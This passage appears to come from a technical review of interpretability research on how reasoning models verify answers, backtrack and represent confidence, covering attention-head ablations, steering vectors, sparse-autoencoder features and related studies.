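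Adding the probe's direction to the activations can also change the model's verdict on its answer. In one example, the target was 46 and the model had reached 52. With the direction added in layers 24 to 36, the model wrote "Yes, we got it!" and submitted the wrong equation. In another, it treated a wrong result as correct but then kept trying combinations. These few examples don't show how often the intervention works.

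### Narrowing 33 heads to three

The heads mostly act early and the valid vectors late, so the next step was to find which heads drive which vectors. When a head attends from the current position to an earlier position s with weight A, it adds A W_O W_V x_s to the residual stream, where x_s is the activation at the earlier position and W_O W_V is the head's fixed output matrix. If nothing changed that contribution on the way up, it would shift the two inputs of neuron j by

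A (g_j · W_O W_V x_s) and A (u_j · W_O W_V x_s)

A head can therefore drive a neuron strongly when its matrix W_O W_V produces vectors that line up with g_j and u_j. Lee and colleagues borrow the neuroscience term "receptive field" for the region of activations to which a neuron responds. They score each head by how well its matrix aligns with the receptive fields of the top N valid vectors. The score is approximate because it ignores the normalization steps and the other MLPs between the head and the neuron.

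They then counted how many heads from a ranking they had to switch off before the model failed in every case to accept its correct solutions. They included partial failures, where the model first rejected a solution and accepted it later. With N = 200, switching off three heads was enough: heads 10, 11 and 14 of layer 17.

Other rankings also work but need more heads:

| How the heads were ranked | Heads needed |
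|---|---|
| Alignment with 200 valid vectors | 3 |
| Alignment with 50 valid vectors | 15 |
| Alignment with 300 valid vectors | 12 |
| Share of attention on the target | 8 |
| Similarity to the average of the g and u vectors | 17 |
| Similarity to the probe's direction | 17 |

Three is thus the best result from several settings, and it depends a good deal on N. Other sets of heads also work. The set based on attention leaves out head 11, and the one based on average vectors leaves out head 10. Only head 14 of layer 17 appears in all of them, so it is the best candidate for a part that the check needs, although the paper doesn't report the effect of removing that head alone.

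### Switching the parts off

In the main test, Lee and colleagues used 300 problems on which the model had originally found a solution and accepted it. They let the model write 100 tokens and switched off the chosen parts each time it was about to mark an attempt. They counted an intervention as successful if the model reached the right number but never accepted it.

With all 33 heads removed, or only the three in layer 17, the model almost always wrote the target number, marked it as wrong and kept searching indefinitely. For comparison, Lee and colleagues averaged five runs with 33 random heads removed and five with three random heads removed. This checks whether removing any few heads would have the same effect, but it is a fairly easy test because most of the 576 heads pay little attention to the target. Removing three of the other 30 heads that do attend to it would have been a harder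 test.

Switching off the three heads also reduced the activity of most of the top valid vectors to near zero, and often to below zero. This supports the proposal that the heads first detect the match and the later MLPs then turn it into words that indicate success.

Without the heads, the model marks even correct attempts "not", which is the right mark for nearly all attempts in a search. So the heads seem to supply the evidence the model needs to write "this works", and without that evidence it rejects the attempt. This defect never causes the model to submit a wrong equation, but it keeps the model searching indefinitely, even after it has found a correct one.

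Switching off the valid vectors had a weaker effect than switching off the heads. Lee and colleagues set 50 of the vectors to zero in each layer from 18 to 36. After correct attempts, the average probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to 0.51, and the probability of "not" was 0.49. With the heads off instead, "not" was close to certain. The heads' information must therefore also reach the output by routes other than the valid vectors.

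One such route runs, oddly, through the invalid vectors. Removing both the valid and the invalid vectors disrupted acceptance more than removing the valid ones alone, although one might expect the loss of the failure signal to help the model accept. The explanation lies in the SiLU function:

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

For negative z, SiLU(z) is a small negative number, not zero. Suppose the model has found the right answer, so an invalid neuron is idle, with g · x = −2 and u · x = 1. Its activation is SiLU(−2) × 1 ≈ −0.24. The neuron still adds its vector, multiplied by −0.24, to the residual stream, which pushes away from failure. The reversed vectors also have meanings. For example, one invalid vector in layer 27 promotes words such as "inefficient", and its reverse promotes "successful".

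One idle invalid neuron, with an activation of −0.24, has little effect. A valid neuron with g · x = 3 and u · x = 1 has an activation of about 2.86, twelve times as large in magnitude. But there are hundreds of invalid neurons, and a dozen idling at −0.24 push toward success about as hard as that one valid neuron, if the vectors are equally long and the invalid ones all point directly away from success. Zeroing the valid vectors does not remove this push. The push would not exist with ReLU, an older activation function that returns exactly zero for negative inputs.

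### The base model and a larger reasoning model

Lee and colleagues repeated the ablations on Qwen2.5-3B as it was before reinforcement learning. The base model doesn't produce such orderly traces on its own, so they put five worked examples in the prompt. Removing the full set of previous-token heads again almost always stopped the model from accepting correct solutions, at least at first. Removing only the three heads from layer 17 did so less often. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened a check the base model could already do and concentrated it in fewer heads.

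The second comparison was with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a distilled model that can reason about many subjects, using the same kind of prompt. To avoid training a new probe, Lee and colleagues transferred the old one. They used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from the small model's token vectors to the larger model's, then applied the map to the probe's direction. The vectors they found this way in the larger model also promote words such as "success", "equal" and "cannot".

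The attention heads were much harder to identify. When the threshold was lowered to 5% of attention, 552 of the model's 1,920 heads qualified, and the scoring method reduced these only to 351, or 18% of all heads. Removing either set mostly produced partial failures, in which the model marked a correct solution as wrong and then recovered, as in "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Removing the heads that met the original 10% threshold caused complete failures in 0.4% of cases and partial failures in 25%. When the heads that met a 2.5% threshold were removed, the model often stopped following the format.

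Lee and colleagues take the recoveries as a hint of a larger verification circuit, but timing may also have contributed. In the main experiment, the heads were off only while the model chose its mark. If the same was true here, they were working again by the time the model wrote "Wait", and the model could have used them to recheck its answer. The small model could have done this too, but usually didn't. On this reading, the 14B model has an additional habit of reconsidering its verdicts, but not necessarily a second mechanism for reaching them.

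Lee and colleagues claim only to have found parts that the check needs, not a complete account of verification. They also stress that in Countdown the right result is in the prompt, so the model can check its answer against it, which they call context-based verification. Most reasoning has no such target. A model can detect that "17 × 6 = 92" is wrong only if it has learned or can compute that the product is 102. They call this prior-based verification and expect it to use similar directions, but they did not test it.

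### Checking without a target in the prompt

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small language models, none of them reasoning models, short arithmetic solutions to judge as valid or invalid. Two of the models are instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, one general and one specialized in mathematics, and the others are the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini. A typical solution adds 5 and 8 and then gives the number of apples Jane has. The right sum always lies between 10 and 19, and so does any wrong number that replaces it.

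The models did fairly well when the error appeared in only one place, such as "5 + 8 = 16" followed by 13 apples. They were tested on pairs made up of a faulty solution and its correct counterpart. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged about 60% of pairs correctly, and the mathematics version of the model judged 99% correctly. When the same wrong number appeared in both places, so that 5 + 8 = 16 and Jane had 16 apples, Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 12%, and it called most of these solutions valid. All four models could complete the sum itself correctly every time.

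Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the judgement to what they call consistency heads, in the lower and middle layers. One of them, head 2 of layer 12 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, attends strongly from the final answer to the earlier result when their digits match. These heads compare two numbers in the solution, much as the Countdown heads do, so a solution that repeats its mistake in both places passes. To test this, the researchers ran the model on a solution with the repeated error but gave six consistency heads the activations they would have had if the two numbers had differed. The model then detected many more of the errors. The researchers used six other heads, chosen at random, as a control.

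The model can compute the correct sum but doesn't use it, apparently because it computes the sum too late. A probe could read the correct result only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports results consistent with this explanation. Its probes recovered both the model's own output and the true result, and detected errors with 80 to 90% accuracy in later layers.

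Bertolazzi and colleagues then made the late information available earlier by taking the activation from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated result and adding it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with no marked loss on solutions that had only one error. So the model does compute the information it needs to reject "5 + 8 = 16", but too late for its check to use. The experiment covers only sums of two single-digit numbers, and nobody has shown that larger models or reasoning models have the same gap.

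If they do, it would help explain why a written check is useful. When a model writes "let me recompute: 5 + 8 = 13", a result from its late layers becomes a token that the early layers can read at the next step. The model can then compare 13 with the 16 it wrote before, so it is checking against the context instead of against its knowledge. The repair of the ethoxy weight in the first section follows this pattern, with the model recalculating before it makes the correction. This is an inference from the arithmetic experiments, and none of these studies tested it on a reasoning trace.

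*The Termination Circuit*, a forum post on the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B, describes a check that comes closer to using the model's knowledge. The author inserted the sentence in which the model finally states its answer at an earlier point in the trace, when the model could already give the right answer if forced to. The model ended its reasoning at once in 94% of traces. It did so in 8% when the sentence contained a different number, and in 16% when the right sentence was inserted before the model could produce the answer. A few MLPs near the end of the network accounted for most of the decision to stop, and attention heads contributed very little directly.

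The post interprets this as the model comparing the stated answer with one it has computed internally. That may be right, since the prompt contains no target. But by the time the model can answer, its trace may already contain the number as an intermediate result. Earlier heads could then have matched the stated answer to that number, as in Countdown, and the late MLPs would only act on the match. Testing only traces in which the number had not yet appeared would distinguish the two explanations.

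The evidence doesn't support a division in which attention heads check against the context and MLPs check against knowledge. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examined how fourteen models represent whether a statement is true. At the layer where truth was easiest to read, attention contributed more than the MLP, and one block later the MLP pushed in the opposite direction.

### Checking in models trained to search

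Countdown is a search problem, and several other groups have studied the internals of small transformers trained on search. Most of these models never learned ordinary language, so they are evidence of what the architecture can do but don't show what a reasoning model does.

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on Sudoku. The training traces came from a conventional solver and included special tokens for starting a guess and abandoning a failed one. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles. In its middle layers, individual heads attend to particular rows, columns or boxes and lower the scores of digits already present there. Replacing one such head's output with its average raised the scores of illegal moves in that head's region by 0.9 to 1.7 and slightly lowered those in a comparable region.

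The final MLP has 91 neurons that each respond to a single cell, and only when exactly one digit is still possible there. Each one raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by about 3. The earlier layers have already ranked the correct digit first in 98.8% of cases, so the neuron doesn't have to select it. Disabling the neuron for one cell reduced the probability of the correct move there by 0.59 but had almost no effect on another solvable cell on the same board.

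In the Sudoku model, attention heads gather the evidence and late neurons select the move, which is similar to how the Countdown model works. But the Sudoku model rules out bad moves before making them, whereas the Countdown model writes a result and then checks it. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied forced moves, not the token that abandons a guess, so their circuit does not explain how the model backtracks.

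In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 6 million parameters on 3-SAT logic puzzles, in which a solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. A conventional program worked out the consequences of each choice and wrote any contradiction into the current state. The transformer had to choose the next move, or go back if there was a contradiction. The right time to go back depends only on the current state, however the search got there.

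An ordinary transformer trained on full search traces did not learn this rule. On 28,420 pairs of situations with the same current state but different histories, it made the same choice only 71% of the time. Some of these choices were about what to try next, where several moves can be reasonable, but a separate test found that the model's decision to go back also depended on the history. Phua and colleagues then blocked attention to earlier steps during training and use. Agreement rose to 100%, which this design guarantees. Given only the problem and the current state, the modified transformer solved 93% of the puzzles and the ordinary one solved 5%.

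Reasoning models also learn from traces in which every step follows a long history, so their checks could depend on how the earlier steps went as well as on the step being checked. Phua and colleagues raise this possibility for pretrained language models but did not test it. The Countdown model cannot accept an answer based on history alone, because it also needs the attention heads that read the target.

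Their work also shows how easy the Countdown check is. In a simpler task, the model had to confirm that it had visited all k branches of a tree, with the record of visits scattered through the trace. If it finds each item with probability r, it gets the whole check right with probability about r^k, and the measured accuracy followed this curve closely up to large k. At r = 0.99, a check that needs one item succeeds 99% of the time, and one that needs 64 items succeeds 53% of the time. The Countdown check needs only one item, the target, while a check on a long proof may need many.

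Some searches don't need backtracking. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers to find the next step on a path through a graph. The successful ones worked on all points of the graph at once. For each point, they stored the set of points reachable from it, and they extended these sets from layer to layer. Because these models don't try one path at a time, they have no failed attempts to detect or abandon.

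How much a check helps depends on its errors. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, proved that reflection improves results if the errors of the check stay within certain bounds. A simple case shows why. Suppose a model makes independent attempts, each right with probability p, until one passes its check. The check wrongly rejects a share f of right attempts and wrongly accepts a share a of wrong ones. The accepted answer is then right with probability

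p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)a)

Checking makes the accepted answers more accurate than the attempts as a whole whenever the share of wrong attempts it accepts and the share of right attempts it rejects add up to less than 100%. If only 5% of attempts are right and the check never rejects a right one, accepting 1% of wrong attempts gives 84% accuracy, and accepting 10% gives 34%. Training on a search task like Countdown therefore strongly favors avoiding false acceptances, even when the only reward is for the final answer.

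Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a better check, however. Yu and colleagues found that it made tiny transformers reflect often and improved their accuracy on familiar problems, but mainly by exploiting shallow statistical patterns. It didn't reliably reduce verification errors. The Countdown model may have escaped this problem because its base model could already match one number to another.

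The largest models in this line of work are gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open reasoning models from OpenAI. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* studies them on a puzzle adapted from the Tower of Hanoi. Both models solve it about 95% of the time at high reasoning effort. The researchers corrected some wrong checks in the traces and corrupted some right ones, which changed the accuracy of the final solution. So on this task, the later reasoning depends on the results of the written checks.

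They then looked for the parts responsible. In these models, each MLP layer is a set of smaller networks called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. A small number of experts strongly affected verification, and the researchers could make the models verify by combining these experts' outputs. This result extends the search for such parts to models many times larger than Qwen2.5-3B. However, the experts in gpt-oss may affect only whether a check takes place, while the three heads in the Countdown model affect the check's verdict.

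## Directions that make a model backtrack more or less

The attention heads in the Countdown model serve one narrow check. Other researchers have looked for a single direction in a model's activations that they can turn up or down to get more or less backtracking on any kind of problem. Such directions are fairly easy to find, at least in distilled models, but it is harder to explain why they work. A vector that makes a model write "Wait" might represent doubt, just make that word more likely, or disrupt the model's reasoning enough to cause real mistakes that it then goes back to.

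### A vector made from labelled sentences

Venhoff and colleagues listed the behaviours they found in 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o. The list includes backtracking, uncertainty estimation (stating how confident the model is) and example testing (trying a case to check a hypothesis). They then compared five R1-Distill models with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. Backtracking appeared in 4% of the R1-Distill models' sentences and 1% of the ordinary models'. For uncertainty estimation, the figures were 9% and 2%. Example testing hardly differed, at 6% and 5%.

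They built steering vectors for three distilled models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. The models wrote traces of up to 1,000 tokens for these tasks.
2. GPT-4o split the traces into passages and labelled each with a behaviour.
3. For each passage, the researchers averaged the activations over the token just before it and the passage itself, up to ten tokens. The earlier token is there to capture the moment when the model turns to the behaviour.
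4. In every layer, they took the difference of means between one behaviour and the whole dataset, and rescaled it to the length of the model's mean activation.
5. They estimated how much the vector would change the model's next-token probabilities in each layer, and chose a layer where the effect was large.
6. They added or subtracted the vector while the model worked on 50 new tasks, and measured the share of each behaviour again.

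Step 5 relies on attribution patching, a cheap approximation to activation patching. Running the model again for every vector, layer and passage would take a long time. Attribution patching instead computes how sensitive the output measure L is to each activation a, and estimates the effect of adding the vector u as

ΔL ≈ u · ∂L/∂a

One backward pass through the network gives these sensitivities for every layer. The estimates are reliable only for small changes, and a steering vector as long as the mean activation is too large, so they are better for choosing a layer than for predicting what steering will do.

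For backtracking, the researchers chose layer 12 in the Llama model, layer 17 in the smaller Qwen model and layer 29 in the larger one, all towards the middle of the network. The Llama model's first layers also had high scores, but the researchers skipped them because the vectors there closely resembled the embeddings of particular tokens, which are the vectors that represent words at the model's input.

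Adding the vectors increased backtracking, uncertainty and example testing, and subtracting them reduced these behaviours. Venhoff and colleagues show the sizes of the changes in a bar chart without giving the numbers. Reductions in backtracking are hard to measure because an unsteered trace contains only roughly one sentence of it (4% of about 28 sentences).

The backtracking and uncertainty vectors point in moderately similar directions. Venhoff and colleagues suggest this is because models often express doubt before changing course, and they argue from the steering results that the two mechanisms are still distinct. But Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes labels real backtracking as uncertainty, and such mislabeling would also make the vectors similar.

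The averaging window is a bigger problem, because it usually includes the hesitation token. In one example, a model is working on a riddle whose answer is a map, and GPT-4o labels a sentence that starts "Wait, perhaps it refers to something" as backtracking. The activations at "Wait" must contain information about the word itself, so an average over such passages does too, whatever else it captures.

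### Directions found with sparse autoencoders

Labelling limits the search to behaviours someone thought of beforehand. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) calls manual inspection of traces subjective for this reason. A sparse autoencoder learns features without labels, but it produces thousands, so researchers still need a way to pick out the ones that matter.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, picked them with a list of words. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using a billion tokens, half from ordinary chats and half from reasoning traces. To build the list, they looked for words that are much more frequent in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in reference solutions to the same problems. They dropped words that are common in books and chose ten from the rest. Each feature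 i then got a score:

ReasonScoreᵢ = (share of activity near the ten words) × Hᵢ^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere)

The share is the feature's average activation divided by the sum of all features' averages in the same text. "Near" means from two tokens before a listed word to three tokens after it. Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds equally to all of them. A feature that responds equally to two of the ten has H = log 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.30 and keeps 43% of its first term. The score therefore favors features that respond to hesitant words in general over those that respond only to "wait".

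The researchers took the 200 features with the highest scores, read passages where each was active, and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered with one feature at a time:

x′ = x + 2 f_max d

Here d is the feature's direction and f_max is the feature's highest activation in a sample of traces, so the push is twice its largest contribution in that sample.

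Amplifying nine of the 46 features raised accuracy on MATH-500 by at least half a percentage point. Amplifying 29 others had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and amplifying the remaining eight lowered it by up to four. Galichin and colleagues ran further tests on these nine and on feature 3942, which shortens traces. The table gives some of the results, with each answer chosen by majority vote among four attempts. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

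| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per trace, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14,700 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14,100 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |

According to the abstract, amplifying the features improves performance and produces longer traces, but the two effects are only loosely related. Feature 61104 gave the largest gain on AIME, only four more problems solved out of 30, yet it made traces slightly shorter on all three benchmarks.

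The MATH-500 results have another weakness, since the researchers chose the nine features for doing well on the same problems. With accuracy around 90%, a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a feature could pass the half-point threshold by luck. The scores on the other two benchmarks don't have this problem. But the main comparison is with no steering, and showing that these 46 features are special would require a comparison with random features.

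*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RISE, a method that finds features without a word list and treats each step of a trace as one unit. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who trained probes for correct answers.) The RISE team ran R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 500 MATH problems, recorded the activation at the line break that ends each step, and trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on these activations.

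Labels came in only afterwards. GPT-5 classified the steps as reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other. The researchers looked up which features were most active on reflection, discarded those that were also strongly active on other behaviours, and averaged the rest into one reflection vector w. At the end of each step, they changed the last layer's activation h in proportion to how much of w it already contained:

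h′ = h + β(w · h)w

With β = −1 this removes the component along w, and with β = 1 it doubles it. On AIME 2025, the number of reflection steps changed as follows:

| β | Reflection steps | Change |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 58.6 | −35% |
| −1 | 73.6 | −19% |
| 0 | 90.5 | |
| 1 | 131.0 | +45% |
| 1.5 | 166.9 | +84% |

The vector can therefore raise or lower reflection by degrees. It also worked on other subjects without retraining. On GPQA Diamond, it raised reflection steps from 53 to 63 or lowered them to 45, and a similar vector for backtracking raised backtracking steps from 12 to 20 or lowered them to 6. The effects went in the same direction in Qwen3-8B, which is not an R1-Distill model. However, completely removing the component along the reflection vector left about four-fifths of the reflection, so most reflection does not depend on this direction at this point in the network.

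Zhang and colleagues also searched for directions related to confidence, which they defined through the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is low when one token gets nearly all the probability. They optimized a weight for each feature so that adding the weighted features would minimize entropy, then built a steering vector from the features with the highest weights. Steering with this vector reduced reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Steps that had begun with "Wait" or "Alternatively" now tended to begin with numbers and calculations. The model solved six of the 30 problems with steering and seven without, a difference too small to show whether the missing checks mattered.

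"Confidence" here means certainty about the next token. A model can be certain that the next word is "Wait" even when it is unsure of its answer, so this vector differs from an estimate of whether the answer is right. In a further test, adjusting a mix of three confidence vectors separately for each question raised accuracy by up to 4.7 points and reduced the number of tokens by about 14%.

### Three explanations for the same effect

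A vector could increase backtracking just by making the word "Wait" more likely. A model that has written "Wait" will usually go on to write a check, because checks follow that word in its training data.

This is almost certainly how the RISE vectors work in the experiments above. They act on the output of the last layer, just before it is converted into token scores, and only at the end of a step. They can therefore directly change only the first token of the next step. Later tokens change because the model generates them from the text so far. The experiment shows how much changing the opening words can affect the rest of the output, but it can't show that the model has an internal state of reflection.

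A vector in a middle layer could do more than make the model write "wait". Ward and colleagues' direction, for example, works through later layers instead of promoting the word directly, but those layers might still only turn it into the word. A better control is to raise the score of "Wait" by itself until the word appears as often as it does under steering, then compare the traces. If the model's checks are equally frequent and equally good, the vector adds nothing beyond the word. Another control is to forbid all the hesitation tokens and see whether the steered model still backtracks using different words.

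**The vector disturbs the model.** Adding any large vector can damage the model's computation, which may make it hesitate more or make mistakes that it then corrects. The restarts that McKenzie and colleagues caused by steering towards irrelevant topics may be an example, since one of the features they used represents body positions, which are unrelated to backtracking.

A steering vector might change how often a model backtracks just by disturbing its activations, so researchers compare it with an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. Ward and colleagues tried random noise, the mean activation, larger activations overall, and vectors for other behaviours such as deduction. None of these affected the model's use of "Wait" nearly as much as their backtracking vector. Disturbance is also a less likely explanation if adding and subtracting the vector have opposite effects, since there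 is no obvious reason for damage to reverse with the sign. If the steered text contains more mistakes, researchers can give it to the unsteered model, as McKenzie and colleagues did, to test whether the mistakes alone prompt the corrections.

**The direction may represent a state that the model itself uses**, such as doubt about the last step. Steering alone can't establish this. If it does, the direction should also become active in unsteered traces shortly before the model backtracks, and respond to things that ought to cause backtracking, such as an error. Removing only this natural activity should prevent the backtracking.

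The direction that Ward and colleagues found is a weak probe, so it does poorly on the first of these tests. They also investigated whether it represents something abstract, such as uncertainty, but got no clear result. They derived it from the base model's activations, which is relevant to what reasoning training adds. The direction from the informal patching experiment on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B comes closer, because it responds to planted errors and affects whether the model corrects them.

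The first and third explanations can both be true, because a state of doubt could only show up in the text by making some word more likely. The controls help determine whether the word reflects any underlying state.

### Do the features track reasoning?

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that many so-called reasoning features respond to words and phrases that happen to accompany reasoning. They begin with a simple mathematical model of why an autoencoder might prefer such features. Suppose that an activation during reasoning is

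h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is a fixed direction for a cue such as the word "wait", and g is random variation spread over k − 1 other directions, standing for the many ways to express the same reasoning. The autoencoder pays a penalty λ for each unit of feature activity. It then recovers the cue with strength a − λ/2, if that is positive, while the expected squared size of what it recovers from the rest is at most

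b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

If a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue keeps three-quarters of its strength. If the variation is spread over 100 directions, u is 2.5 and the autoencoder recovers at most 1.4% of the variation's squared size, because each of the 100 parts is usually too small to justify the penalty.

However, the disputed claim that only the cue has a fixed direction is an assumption of the theoretical model. If reflection also had one, the autoencoder would keep it just as easily. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation, and their case depends on their experiments.

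They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. One of the models was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the autoencoder that Galichin and colleagues had trained, and the others were ordinary Gemma and Llama models. For each combination, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from general web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into web text. They tried several ways of inserting the tokens and counted the strongest result.

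Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the share was 77% on a set of mathematics traces and 59% on general questions. Large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, appeared in 46% of the features on the mathematics traces and 25% on the general questions.

A real doubt feature might fail this test, because "Wait" inserted into a web page may be a reasonable sign that the writer has had second thoughts. The insertion shows that the word is enough to activate the feature, but the feature could also respond to doubt expressed in other ways.

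The second experiment deals with this better. Ma and colleagues took 248 features that had passed the first test and had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detected. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning text that contained the suspected pattern, and paraphrased real reasoning to avoid the pattern. The non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half its maximum on the original traces, and the paraphrased reasoning counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

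None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Gemini classified 33 of the 40 features tested as false leads with high confidence.

The paraphrases are the paper's strongest evidence, because a feature that represents a kind of reasoning should still activate when the wording changes. But the standard is strict, since a useful feature can have exceptions, and a capable model with ten attempts may find them for almost any feature. The main experiments don't include a feature already known to track a computation, so they don't show that such a feature would pass.

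Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with three features, and accuracy never improved. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but one feature reduced the score on GPQA Diamond from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the steering probably disrupted the model's ability to answer at all. Since Gemma-3-12B is not a reasoning model, these results don't contradict the gains in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

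The critique is narrower than its title suggests. It covers only single features, and Ma and colleagues say that reasoning could be spread across many features, or that one feature could combine reasoning with cues. They tested 100 features they had selected themselves from the R1-Distill-Llama-8B autoencoder, not the 46 that Galichin and colleagues had chosen by hand. The same objection could still apply to those 46, perhaps more strongly, because the score used to find them rewards activity near ten particular words. Venhoff and colleagues' vectors don't come from an autoencoder, and nobody has run the paraphrase test on them, though it would be easy.

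Galichin and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Some of the same researchers have since found a similar problem in another kind of model. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which scores the steps of other models' solutions. They found 50 features that were consistently more active on the output of reasoning models than on ordinary solutions. Forty of these responded to things like spacing, punctuation and special characters, and the other ten to mathematical content or the structure of the argument.

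## Internal confidence and the choice to stop or reconsider

Most of the steering vectors above came from text that someone had already classed as backtracking or reflection. Researchers can also start from a possible cause, the model's confidence in its answer, and test whether raising or lowering it changes what the model does next. That means keeping three things apart:

- **Verbalized confidence** is the number or phrase a model produces when someone asks how sure it is.
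- **Internal confidence** is whatever in the activations represents how likely the answer is to be right. Researchers can only infer it.
- **Commitment** is a behaviour. The model states an answer and then ends its reasoning instead of carrying on.

A model can commit to an answer without being confident in it, as when its reasoning trace ends with a remark that it has spent long enough and will go with what it has. More often, the model keeps reasoning after it has reached an answer.

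### One answer, proposed many times

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 32B Think and Qwen3-32B are RL-trained, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is distilled. Each model wrote four traces per question on up to 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. Three benchmarks cover mathematics (AIME 2026, OMEGA-500 and GSM8K), and two are multiple-choice sets on science and general knowledge (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro).

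A language model then picked out the answer proposals, counting "Therefore, I think the answer is X" but not "Maybe the answer is X." About 89% of its picks matched hand labels, but it missed about a fifth of the proposals in mathematics traces, so the proposal counts for those traces are probably a little low.

| Model | Traces with only one answer | Proposals in those traces | Proposals in traces with two answers |
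|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 84.4% | 8.6 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 11.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 11.2 |

On average, 87% of traces contain only one distinct answer. Models propose an answer about eight times per trace across all traces, and about six times in those with only one distinct answer. Hard problems don't explain the repetition, since in single-answer traces R1-Distill-Qwen-32B proposed its answer 6.2 times on GSM8K's grade-school problems and 4.7 times on the harder AIME problems.

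The pattern also appears in other models. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared each proposed answer with the next one in 3,427 mathematics traces from each of eight models, some RL-trained and some distilled. The two answers were the same in more than 90% of pairs, and in most cases less than 2% of pairs went from a wrong answer to a right one. When they cut traces short at an early proposal and had the model answer immediately, it gave the answer it had just proposed more than 99.5% of the time. However, they had selected traces that reached the right answer at least seven times.

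A model's confidence can change while it checks an answer, even if the answer stays the same. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) give an example from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They ended the reasoning at each token of a trace and recorded the model's answer and stated confidence. The answer was "Cleisthenes" throughout, but confidence rose when the model recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him.

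### Turning confidence into a direction

Cheng and colleagues went back to the finished traces and, after each proposal, added the start of a sentence rating the model's confidence from 0 to 9. Instead of taking the single digit the model would write, they used the probabilities of all ten:

stated confidence = Σ k × p(k), for k from 0 to 9

If the model gives probability 0.2 to the digit 7, 0.5 to 8 and 0.3 to 9, its stated confidence is 1.4 + 4.0 + 2.7 = 8.1.

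Some evidence supports taking such numbers seriously. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same base models, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a calibration error of 0.04, against 0.13 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, though the two were almost equally accurate.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence only reflects how probable the words of its answer were. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which is not a reasoning model, using short answers and no written reasoning. Activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for measures based on token probabilities. When they replaced the line-break activation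 with one from a question where the model was less sure, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged.

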